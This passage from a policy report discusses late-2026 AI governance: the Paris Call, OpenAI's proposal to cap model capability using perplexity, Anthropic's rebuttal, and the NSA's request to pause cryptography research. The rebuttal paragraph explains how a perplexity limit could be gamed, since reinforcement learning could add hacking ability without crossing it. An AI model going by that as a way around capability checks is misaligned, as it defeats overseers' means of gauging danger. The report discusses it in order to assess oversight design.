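The administration showed no more interest in international commitments than in domestic ones. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines, so an American signature would not have obliged any developer to have a model tested.

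OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. Altman and Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This would be a kind of pass standard, though companies would set it by agreement rather than by law.

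OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, then:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)**

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If further training raised that probability to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4, so a lower number means better prediction. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power and does not depend on choosing particular tasks, which makes the measure attractive for an agreement among rivals.

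Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company close to the limit could keep adding dangerous abilities without crossing it.

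Kaplan's objection is persuasive and resembles the problem with the compute thresholds in most of the bills. Perplexity might help decide which models deserve closer testing, but it can't replace tests of what a model can do. The exchange is still useful to Congress because two leading developers have now publicly accepted that, at certain points, a company should have to prove its safeguards before going further, although neither has explained who would check the proof.

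In early December officials were again asking companies for restraint without a law requiring it. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transactions and private messages.

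The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay with one country or a few companies.

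The NSA's concern was reasonable, although its conflict of interest over software flaws also applies to codes. A rule requiring testing only before release would not have helped, because the danger came from research inside the companies. Warner's bill would therefore not have covered this work. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would probably have covered the models, allowing the Energy Department to examine them, but it would not have given anyone the power to stop the research.
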